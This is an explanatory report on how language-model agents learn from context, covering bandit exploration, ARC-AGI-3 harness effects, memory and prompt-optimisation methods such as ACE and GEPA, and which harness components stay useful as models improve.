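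In practice, longer inputs also bring in more unhelpful material. Breunig describes four kinds of failure:

- an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it;
- the model concentrates on a long history and neglects what it learned in training;
- irrelevant details influence the answer;
- instructions, tools or other pieces of context conflict.

Breunig's example of the first is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Red*. In the original game, the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. The model wrongly concluded that it needed tea and spent many hours looking for it. The mistake probably came from training and then stayed in the model's context as the history grew. A stronger model might read that history better and still keep looking for tea.

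### Choosing actions in order to learn

In the cases so far, the information the agent needed was already in its context. Often the agent has to explore, which means acting to get information it doesn't have. This may involve trying an option that looks worse than the best one it knows.

Researchers study exploration with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had models choose one of five buttons in each round. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the others 40%. The prompt described the problem and listed earlier choices and rewards, so the model had to find the best button entirely from context.

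A greedy strategy, which tries every button once and then always picks the one with the best average, often fails here. The best button gives no reward on its first try 40% of the time. If any other button gives a reward on its first try, that button's average stays above zero, and the strategy never goes back to the best one. With these odds, this happens in about 35% of games. Better strategies deliberately return to buttons they have tried only a few times.

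Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B with up to 32 prompt designs. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button altogether in more than 60% of the 500-round games. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and summarized how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each.

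The same prompt failed when it contained the raw history instead of the summary. The raw history included all the necessary information, but GPT-4 did not reliably use it to choose well. Summarizing the history is easy with five buttons because a harness can calculate five averages. It would be much harder for an agent looking for the cause of a software fault, since simple averages can't describe what the agent has learned.

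These models came from different developers or generations, so the experiment doesn't isolate size. Schmied and colleagues compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on similar problems with 50 rounds. With ten buttons and the ability to reason in writing, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best button they had found.

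Model size made more difference to another weakness, the tendency to copy the most frequent action in the context. The researchers gave the models artificial histories in which one button appeared repeatedly, regardless of its reward. The 2-billion-parameter model chose that button 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time but was still greedy.

The models also often failed to follow a good strategy when they knew one. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, 64% of their actions were still greedy. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the models with rewards from the games, which made them explore more, but still too little.

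According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), prompting is enough for some exploration problems, but others still need an explicit bandit algorithm. The most striking recent progress has been on a harder test, where the agent also has to discover the rules.

### Learning unfamiliar games

In ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), an agent plays small games it has never seen, with no instructions. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the agent can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Later levels combine things the agent learned in earlier ones.

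The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful player finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the 25 public games, even though every game is one that people can solve.

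At the launch in March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. In a game with five levels, an agent would score about 0.5% by finishing only the first level, with almost four times as many actions as a person. ARC Prize's standard harness has since produced much higher scores on games it keeps private:

| 2026 | Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
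| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 80% |

The Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder. For Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% in November, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% from the December results. Progress was uneven. Between the March launch and GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

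TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra, with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, already needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. An agent that explored as poorly as the earlier bandit players could hardly be so efficient, so the weakness in those experiments is not a permanent limit on language models. However, discovering a game's visible rules is different from choosing between buttons with random rewards.

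### Why size alone cannot explain the scores

The usual obstacles are unpublished parameter counts and differences in training. The harness also has such a large effect that the same model can get very different scores with different harnesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI found that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the context could hold at most about 42 grids. At each move, the model had to work out the game again from an incomplete record.

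OpenAI then kept the reasoning in the context and switched from deletion to compaction, which replaces older text with a summary when the conversation gets too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.35% for the same model with a more elaborate harness. In that harness, the model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against what has happened and uses it to plan. For some games, the model made a second attempt with more reasoning, and the better score counted.

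Scores on the public games can overstate how well a harness would work elsewhere, since its designers can study those games. The foundation asked researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tested them on the others. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game.

GPT-6 Astra's results come from private games and show how the effect of the harness depends on the amount of reasoning. The Provider Adapter in the table keeps the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction, while the standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves.

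| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness, probably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. Constantin also notes that Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter.

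These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, whose reasoning models resisted old mistakes without seeing their earlier reasoning. In the adding task, the words and totals in the history contain everything the model needs. In an unfamiliar game, the model's best guess about the rules may appear only in its reasoning, so removing that reasoning removes what the model has learned. Training also matters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the context, while the Qwen3 models learned to reason without it.

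Scores with the standard harness also rose from under 1% to about 80%, so the improvement can't be due only to the harness. Newer models evidently became much better at learning a game from a limited record of their own play. That could come from size, from training on long interactive tasks or from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that practice inflated scores on its earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used the colour code of ARC puzzles in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

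## Carrying lessons from one task to the next in text

When an agent finishes a task, the harness normally starts the next one with a fresh context. Anything the model worked out about a lookup tool or the rules of a game is lost unless the agent or the harness saved it as text. Many systems now save such lessons so an agent can improve over weeks of work through in-context learning alone.

Text saved from earlier tasks can help a lot when the same kind of task comes up again. It has helped much less with problems that share only general principles with earlier ones, and stronger models have not consistently gained more from it.

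### Six steps from an attempt to a better attempt

Suppose the shop's agent can't find a customer's order because orders placed before June need "A-" in front of the number. For the agent to do better next time, six steps have to go right:

1. The agent attempts the task and tries something that reveals the problem. If it gives up after the first failed lookup, it never discovers the prefix.
2. The agent, an automatic test or a person judges the result. A wrong verdict turns a mistake into a lesson.
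3. A model writes the lesson. "Check order numbers carefully" is too vague to help, and "order 4417 needs an A-" is too narrow.
4. The harness stores the lesson somewhere that outlasts the task. It may instead go into a temporary folder, or replace a better note.
5. The harness or the agent retrieves the lesson when a similar task arrives. It may miss the right lesson or bring up one that doesn't apply.
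6. The model applies the lesson. It may ignore it, make a slip in following it, or follow it after the shop has changed its numbering.

By the same formula as for long tasks, 90% success at each step would make the whole cycle work only 53% of the time.

Whether a memory helps can depend on retrieval alone. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agents on several families of code-repair tasks. Average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when the system retrieved each lesson only for tasks in the family it came from, although the proposed lessons and the decisions about which to accept stayed the same. In 27 further comparisons using Qwen3-Coder-Next, this design scored 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates at all.

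### ACE and GEPA

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced a method known as ACE, which keeps lessons in a "playbook", a list of entries that goes into the agent's prompt. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task with the current playbook in its prompt.
2. A model reads the record of the attempt and writes a reflection on it.
3. A model acting as curator turns the reflection into new playbook entries.
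4. On later tasks, the system marks the entries as helpful or harmful, which gives a running count of how useful each one has been.

In *Combee*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks that agents do through the interfaces of simulated apps. After the agent learned from 90 training tasks, one at a time, its average score on new tasks rose from 53.3 to 58.1. The learning cost $1.62.

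*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the prompt. The system runs an agent on some tasks, then uses a model to read the full records, including the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, diagnose what went wrong and propose a new prompt, which the system tests. It keeps several versions on a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other version is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. One prompt might be best for refunds and another for late deliveries, and GEPA then tries to combine their strengths. It beat MIPROv2, the leading earlier method for optimising prompts, by more than 10%, and by 12% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It also did much better than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, although GRPO learned from 24,000 attempts.

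Such results usually come from one round of optimisation against a fixed benchmark. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, object that this doesn't test whether an agent keeps improving after it goes into use. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) comes closer by using streams of tasks that change over time. The three methods it tested with Gemini 3.6 Flash raised performance in most settings, but the methods that learned more from the current tasks also lost more performance on other tasks. ReasoningBank, which retrieves a lesson only for tasks similar to the one it came from, learned about half as much from the current tasks as GEPA but had the smallest losses on other tasks.

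### How much to condense experience

An agent could also read records of its past attempts instead of lessons. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (Shen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, mainly with the model Seed-OSS-36B. The model attempted each training problem several times. One memory stored a successful attempt at each problem, and the other stored a single lesson that the model wrote after reading all its attempts at that problem and their scores. For each new problem, the system retrieved the entries for the most similar training problems.

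Both kinds of memory were much better than none. Lessons beat raw records on WebShop and on SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real software faults, but did slightly worse on competition mathematics. A record of a shopping session contains a lot of irrelevant page text, whereas a worked solution is mostly reasoning. Adding more raw records eventually lowered performance in some tests. Unlike the raw records, the lessons drew on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so their advantage may not come only from being shorter.

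A smaller memory can also work better than a full one. When Shen and colleagues grouped similar lessons and kept one from each group, a medium-sized memory worked best. The full memory always contained closer matches to the new problem, but near-identical lessons give a model fewer approaches to choose from than varied ones.

They also derived a limit on how much an agent has to write. If each token of its output carries at least *h* bits of uncertainty, then

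expected output length ≤ [*H*(*Y* | *x*) − *I*] / *h*

Here *H*(*Y* | *x*) is the uncertainty about the output for task *x* without a lesson, and *I* is the amount the lesson removes. With 2,000 bits of uncertainty and *h* = 0.5, the limit is 4,000 tokens, and a lesson that removes 500 bits lowers it to 3,000. In tests, output length closely followed the remaining uncertainty. But the formula doesn't measure correctness, and a false lesson that makes a model confidently wrong also removes uncertainty.

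Condensing becomes harder when many copies of an agent work in parallel, because the curator has to merge all their reflections. In their Combee study, Li and colleagues tested this on Formula, a set of financial calculations. Accuracy was 87.0% when ACE processed reflections one at a time and 72.5% when it merged 100 at once, although all 100 fitted within the model's 128,000-token window. Merging 100 at once also reduced the playbook from 264 entries to 21. Of the 264 entries, 19 proved helpful at least three times, but none of the 21 did, because general reminders had replaced specific advice such as how to round.

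On AppWorld, however, moderate merging helped. Merging one reflection at a time scored 58.1, while merging five or ten at a time scored 63.7 and 65.4. The score fell only at 40, to 55.7. To prevent this drop, the researchers copy each reflection, shuffle the copies into small groups, merge within each group, and then merge the results. This raised the score with 40 reflections to 65.8.

### Separating learning from prior ability

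A high score after a series of tasks may show only that the model was good to begin with. *Continual Learning Bench*, from Snorkel AI and university researchers, therefore runs each system on the same tasks with and without its earlier experience. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

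The benchmark covers six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The table compares models that kept the whole history in context with models that kept their own notes. The level is the score with full history, on a scale where GPT-5.4's score without experience is 0% and the maximum score is 100%.

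| Model | Level, full history | Gain, full history | Gain, own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Snorkel AI concludes that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but the results with GPT-5.4 only partly support this. ACE gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the full history. Mem0, which extracts facts automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, gained 20.2%, as much as the full history. The sequences are also short, with tens of problems each. A history of several months might not fit in the context window, and models lose accuracy on long inputs.

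The higher-tier models gained less here, though the difference between Opus and Sonnet is within the margin of error. The difference between the two Gemini models exceeds it. Opus also did not start higher. Its gain was almost twice its level, which implies that it scored below GPT-5.4 without experience. Common failures included keeping an early mistaken belief and relying too heavily on the last few problems.

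Memory does better on other benchmarks. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with ten combinations of harness and memory, and every model scored higher with any of the memory systems than with none. No memory system was best for all ten models, and adding one to a harness's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCL* that many benchmarks string tasks together without making sure that earlier ones contain anything useful for later ones. They tested memory designs on coding, research and language reasoning tasks, using both ordinary sequences and sequences built so that a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from one task is useful in another. Differences between the designs were clear only in the purpose-built sequences. In ordinary sequences and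 on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. The study compares memory designs, so it doesn't show whether stronger models benefit more.

### What agents keep when left to choose

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses a sequence of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each of 25 rules appears eight times, always with a new grid, so an agent can reuse the rule but not the answer. For each puzzle, the agent can request up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts. The penalty is one point for each example or wrong attempt and 16 points for failing the puzzle.

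After 200 puzzles, the researchers stopped all further learning and tested the agent on new grids for the 25 known rules and on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They compared its costs with those of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

The table gives the share saved on the known rules. "None" means no measurable saving. The models in the first three rows worked in a harness called prime-agent, except that the range for GPT-6 Luna covers three harnesses.

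| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness as supplied | none | 25% | none |
| Request to save anything useful | none | 26% | 42% |
| Instructions to save a tested program for each rule | none | 74% | 62–72% |
| Software that replays old worked examples | 37% | 44% | not listed |
| Software that saves and reruns programs | 65% | 81% | not listed |

Every agent was told in its prompt that puzzles would return and that it would lose points for using examples. Even so, agents that chose their own notes saved few or no points, fewer than simple software that replayed old examples. When instructed to keep a runnable program, GLM and GPT-6 Luna saved most of the points they would otherwise have lost. They could use a memory well but did not set one up without guidance. Kimi K3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, saving nothing measurable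 with its own notes and 66% with the instructions.

Lenton and colleagues traced the losses to different steps of the cycle. In 600 sessions with prime-agent, GPT-6 Luna never saved a note where later sessions could find it. GLM saved a rule for all 25 puzzles, but the harness showed only six notes at the start of a session and selected them before it had any information about which puzzle was coming. GLM returned to a puzzle with a saved rule 154 times, and the harness showed it that rule on 40 of them. GLM's cost was 10.6% of the maximum on those 40 returns and 23.7% on the rest.

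Qwen had trouble applying notes. Lenton and colleagues gave it programs that GLM had written and told it to look for them. In the last 50 puzzles, it opened the right file 30 times. The program would have produced the correct grid in 27 of those cases, but Qwen solved only 17.

Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load in these runs, which could have put the harness at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated some runs with the skills working, the results did not change measurably.

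### Whether stronger models gain more from memory

With instructions to store programs, GLM saved 74% and Qwen saved nothing. Much of this difference came from operating the harness, so it isn't strong evidence that better models gain more. Qwen often failed to write an action that the software could read, and in its harness runs it gave up on 48% to 68% of the puzzles, mostly for this reason. When software stored and reran the programs, Qwen saved 65% and GLM saved 81%.

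The order is reversed when the savings are measured in percentage points. Without memory, Qwen used about 65% of the maximum cost on the known rules and GLM about 19%, so the same software saved Qwen about 42 points and GLM about 16.

Notes apparently help a model only if it can manage them well, though a harness can do some of that work for a weaker model. Above that threshold, the evidence shows no steady increase in the benefit. GPT-6 Luna saved no more than GLM when following the same instructions, and higher-tier models gained less on *Continual Learning Bench*. None of these experiments isolates the effect of size.

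Notes can also lose value when a different model reads them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a method for building contexts and reports that the resulting contexts still lose some performance when they pass from a strong model to a weak one, but 4–7% less than contexts built by other methods.

### The dispute over weight updates

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can learn a job from text alone or whether its weights have to change. *Combee* (Li et al., April 2026) takes the first view, calling context "a powerful learning medium" that needs no change to the weights. GEPA's result against reinforcement learning is the best support for this view. A reward is one number for a whole attempt, while a model that reads the record can identify the step that failed and write down how to avoid it. Snorkel AI's results also favour text in its plainest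 form, the full history, but the benchmark's first round included no method that changes weights.

Lenton and colleagues argued in November 2026 for carrying lessons in a model's weights. In their main experiments on ARC-AGI-1, no form of notes produced measurable savings on the 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They then trained Qwen to imitate GLM's replies in situations that Qwen itself had reached, adjusting a small set of added weights as the sequence went on. The trained model saved 57% on known rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones.

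Another of their tests rules out the explanation that Qwen had failed to find the right notes. They put all 71 files that GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt. Qwen then saved 64% on known rules, about as much as after training, but still nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. Lenton and colleagues expect that, in the long run, harnesses will mainly train the model inside them instead of accumulating more files.

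Their training method used resources that an agent at work may lack. It needed a stronger model as a teacher, and their attempts to train Qwen without one failed. Training on 200 puzzles took about 263 hours of H100 processor time, at an estimated cost of $1,182. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the harness and 31 outside it. Afterwards it solved 47 to 52, more than it had solved either way before, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves.

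A test with GLM gives little sign that a stronger model could draw general methods from its notes where Qwen could not. GLM was given the 131 functions used to build the known rules. Many of the same operations are useful for unfamiliar puzzles, but GLM used the functions in fewer than a tenth of its attempts and saved nothing.

The results for GEPA and *Continual-ARC* are easier to reconcile than the two positions. GEPA beat reward-based training, which also failed for Lenton and colleagues, but imitating a teacher worked. A teacher's full reply, like a written reflection, contains far more information than a score. The tasks also differ. ACE's lessons helped with new AppWorld tasks because those tasks use the same apps, so a note about how an app behaves still applies. The unfamiliar puzzles share no such facts with the old ones. The shop's order prefix is a fact that a note can record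 without any training. Getting better at diagnosing faults that no note describes is more like solving the unfamiliar puzzles, where only changing the weights helped.

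## Which parts of agent design gain value as models grow

Whether to keep an agent's lessons in notes or train them into the model is partly a choice about where to spend money. A shop with a disappointing agent could also pay for a stronger model, let the current one reason for longer, or give it better access to orders and policies. Some of these investments will lose their value when the next model comes out.

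### Three budgets

In *Context Scaling*, Qiu divides spending on an AI system into three budgets:

- training, which covers the data, parameters and optimisation that produce the model;
- decisions, which covers computation each time the system acts, such as reasoning, trying several answers or checking one;
- context, which covers the tools, search and storage that find information, put it into usable form, choose what the model reads and keep it for later.

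A researcher can measure what one budget contributes by varying it and holding the other two fixed. The shop would test a better order-lookup tool by running the same model with and without it, under the same limit on reasoning. If the shop switched to a reasoning model at the same time, it couldn't tell which change had helped. Even a careful comparison can be imperfect, because a model with a search tool makes extra calls and so uses more of the decision budget. Qiu asks researchers to report such side effects.

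That comparison gives the tool's value for one model. Finding out whether the value changes with a better model takes four runs:

change in value = (new model with tool − new model without) − (old model with tool − old model without)

If a tool raises the old model's score from 60% to 75% and the new model's from 80% to 85%, its benefit has fallen from 15 points to 5, although the new model with the tool still scores highest.

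Qiu predicts that hand-built ways of selecting and formatting context, such as rules for splitting documents and fixed recipes for summaries, will often lose value as models improve. A strong model may find the right clause in a badly arranged policy without them. Access to current or private information, and ways to store it between tasks, should keep their value wherever a task depends on that information, since training can't supply facts such as whether a parcel arrived this morning. Qiu's position paper reports no experiments.

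### Techniques built around older models

*What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares each of 35 techniques from a 2026 software-engineering conference with a single prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the techniques guide an older model through several steps, whereas Sonnet 4.6 had no tools and no chance to revise its answer. The single prompt did better in 13 cases and worse in 13, with mixed results in the other 9. The table shows the outcomes for five of the strategies these techniques used.

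| Strategy | Single prompt better | Mixed | Original technique better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating several answers and selecting one | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Splitting the reasoning into stages | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Using tests or error messages as feedback | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adding knowledge about the project | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Specialised rules or procedures for a field | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first two strategies mainly add computation to decisions, and newer models evidently need less of that from outside. The last two supply something the bare prompt lacked, which broadly fits Qiu's prediction. But some of the added knowledge came from static analysis, which works out facts from a program's code without running it. Those facts were already implicit in the input, so the technique only represented them better, yet the newer model still did badly without it. On one test of finding security flaws in smart contracts,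 a technique of this kind scored 88.5, while the best single prompt scored 40.

Salsabil and colleagues changed the model and removed the technique at the same time, so they tested only two of the four combinations of model and technique. Their results show that a newer model can often replace a technique, but not whether the technique would also help the newer model. The newer model may also have seen some of the public test questions in training.

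*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tests the same prompts, with and without examples, on an older and a newer model from each of three families, all released before 2025. Examples helped the newer model less than the older one in only one family, GPT. The study counted how many of 195 Python functions each model wrote correctly. Two examples increased that number by about 10% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4o. Without examples the two models did almost equally well, so the smaller gain can't be due to GPT-4o having less room to improve. In the Qwen family, examples lowered the number by 6% for Qwen2 and raised it by 2% for Qwen2.5, both with 7 billion parameters. In the Mistral family, the gain was 11% at 7 billion parameters and 12% at 123 billion.

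Instructions seem to be losing value faster, at least in one product. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt, or standing instructions, of its coding agent Claude Code for its more advanced models.

Breunig expects the work of preparing context to last, but is editing a handbook on it and so has a stake in the question. When the publisher asked whether the book would soon be obsolete, Breunig replied that clear and consistent instructions will always be hard to give, since people struggle to explain things even to each other. Breunig also recalls the hope in 2024 that long context windows would let developers include everything instead of selecting what the model needed. In practice, the extra material caused new errors. Breunig keeps the memory feature of chatbots switched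 off because it mixes notes about work with notes about a family project. These views are compatible with Anthropic's change, since a short prompt can still be hard to get right.

### The same harness on weaker and stronger models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent, a coding harness that gives the model little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product with many tools. On 300 tasks that involved repairing a known fault, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That is a change of only ten tasks, so chance may explain part of it. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and 0.6 points for the strongest.

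Published scores for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, another test of repairs, show a clearer decline in the gain from changing the harness. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to a harness called OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points, from 52.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 5.5 points, from 64.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet had fewer errors left to fix, but that explains only part of the decline, because the switch removed 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors and 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

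The trend reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the full set of 200 tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't manage a complex harness on open-ended work, while strong models can do routine repairs without one. Developers may also have trained recent models specifically on repair tasks.

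They then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them with the two strongest models. The table gives the change in ProgramBench score, in points.

| Component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of long histories | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

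Compression cut the input by 54% and 77%, but it probably removed requirements that the models needed later. This fits Qiu's view of hand-built selection. Compaction was part of the set-up that helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but there it replaced outright deletion. The better components helped the agent explore more sensibly. When recreating jq, a tool for processing data, Qwen3.7-Max tried the original program 133 times with the basic harness and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%.

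Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, or scaffold. The study ran five models with three harnesses: a simple loop, a plan followed by execution, and a team of planner, actor and reviewer. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between its best and worst harness, at 23 points, which fitted the prediction. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap. It was 28 points when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 when those attempts counted as failures. GPT-5.5's scores differed by at most 6 points between harnesses. The simple loop had different web tools from the other two harnesses, which may account for some of the differences.

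Very small models need a different kind of help. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and their own harness, Mingbird, had the highest average score at every size. For the smallest model, removing a rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 of 18 tasks produced no file. Wang and Huang could not tell whether the advantage of a good harness grows or shrinks with model size, because the apparent trend depended on whether they included a harness that none of the small models could operate, and some tasks were already at the maximum score.

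*Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a harness in which the model reviews each of its own proposed steps before carrying it out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher with this harness than with an automatically built software harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 point higher, but Qwen3.6-35B scored 12 points lower. The Qwen model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its reviews did more harm than good.

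A component's value may depend on what it requires of the model, which would help explain these results. Software can block repeated actions no matter how weak the model is, but the block becomes unnecessary once the model stops repeating itself. A review step requires a model that can review well, so it may help only stronger models. On *Continual-ARC*, notes similarly helped only models that could manage them or had software to do it for them.

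There is also a theoretical reason some harnesses may remain useful. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation. Doing the whole computation within the model could then require a larger model or more reasoning steps.

### One agent or several

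A designer can also divide the work among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so it could not score higher merely by doing more work.

On financial analysis, single agents averaged 34.9% and teams with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents averaged 56.8% and teams whose members did not communicate averaged 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Making a wall takes three steps in a fixed order, so the teams used up their budget on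 messages about work that one agent could do alone.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, a team that improves results with today's model may worsen them with its successor on the same task. The threshold is only a rough guide, because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and there are exceptions on both sides of it. On command-line tasks, single agents averaged 34.4%, but teams with a coordinator scored only 27.8%. On office tasks, single agents averaged 62.9%, but teams whose members communicated directly reached 66.4%. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model.

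### Four remedies for a failing agent

Suppose the shop's agent keeps approving refunds it should refuse. According to Qiu, information the agent needs can fail to help in four ways: the system can't reach it, distorts it, leaves it out of the prompt, or delivers it to a model that doesn't use it. The shop can narrow down the cause by pasting the correct policy clause and order record into the prompt by hand. If the agent then decides correctly, better retrieval should help. If it still decides wrongly, the shop can try more examples, fine-tuning or a larger model.

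Examples are the quickest fix to try, and they work well for misunderstandings about format or local conventions. The shop might include two examples where a customer broke the lamp and the right reply was a polite refusal. If the first few examples don't help, forty more of the same kind probably won't either, unless the task is mostly matching new cases to similar old ones.

Retrieval can make up for a model's smaller size when the model lacks a fact. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens and put the three best-matching passages in each prompt. On TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, Llama 2 7B needed under 100 billion tokens of searchable text to beat Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, which were tested without retrieval. On MMLU and medical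 exam questions, which require more reasoning, retrieval did not put the smaller model ahead of the larger one. These results come from old models answering questions about public facts. The case for retrieval is stronger for the shop's order records, which no model has seen in training.

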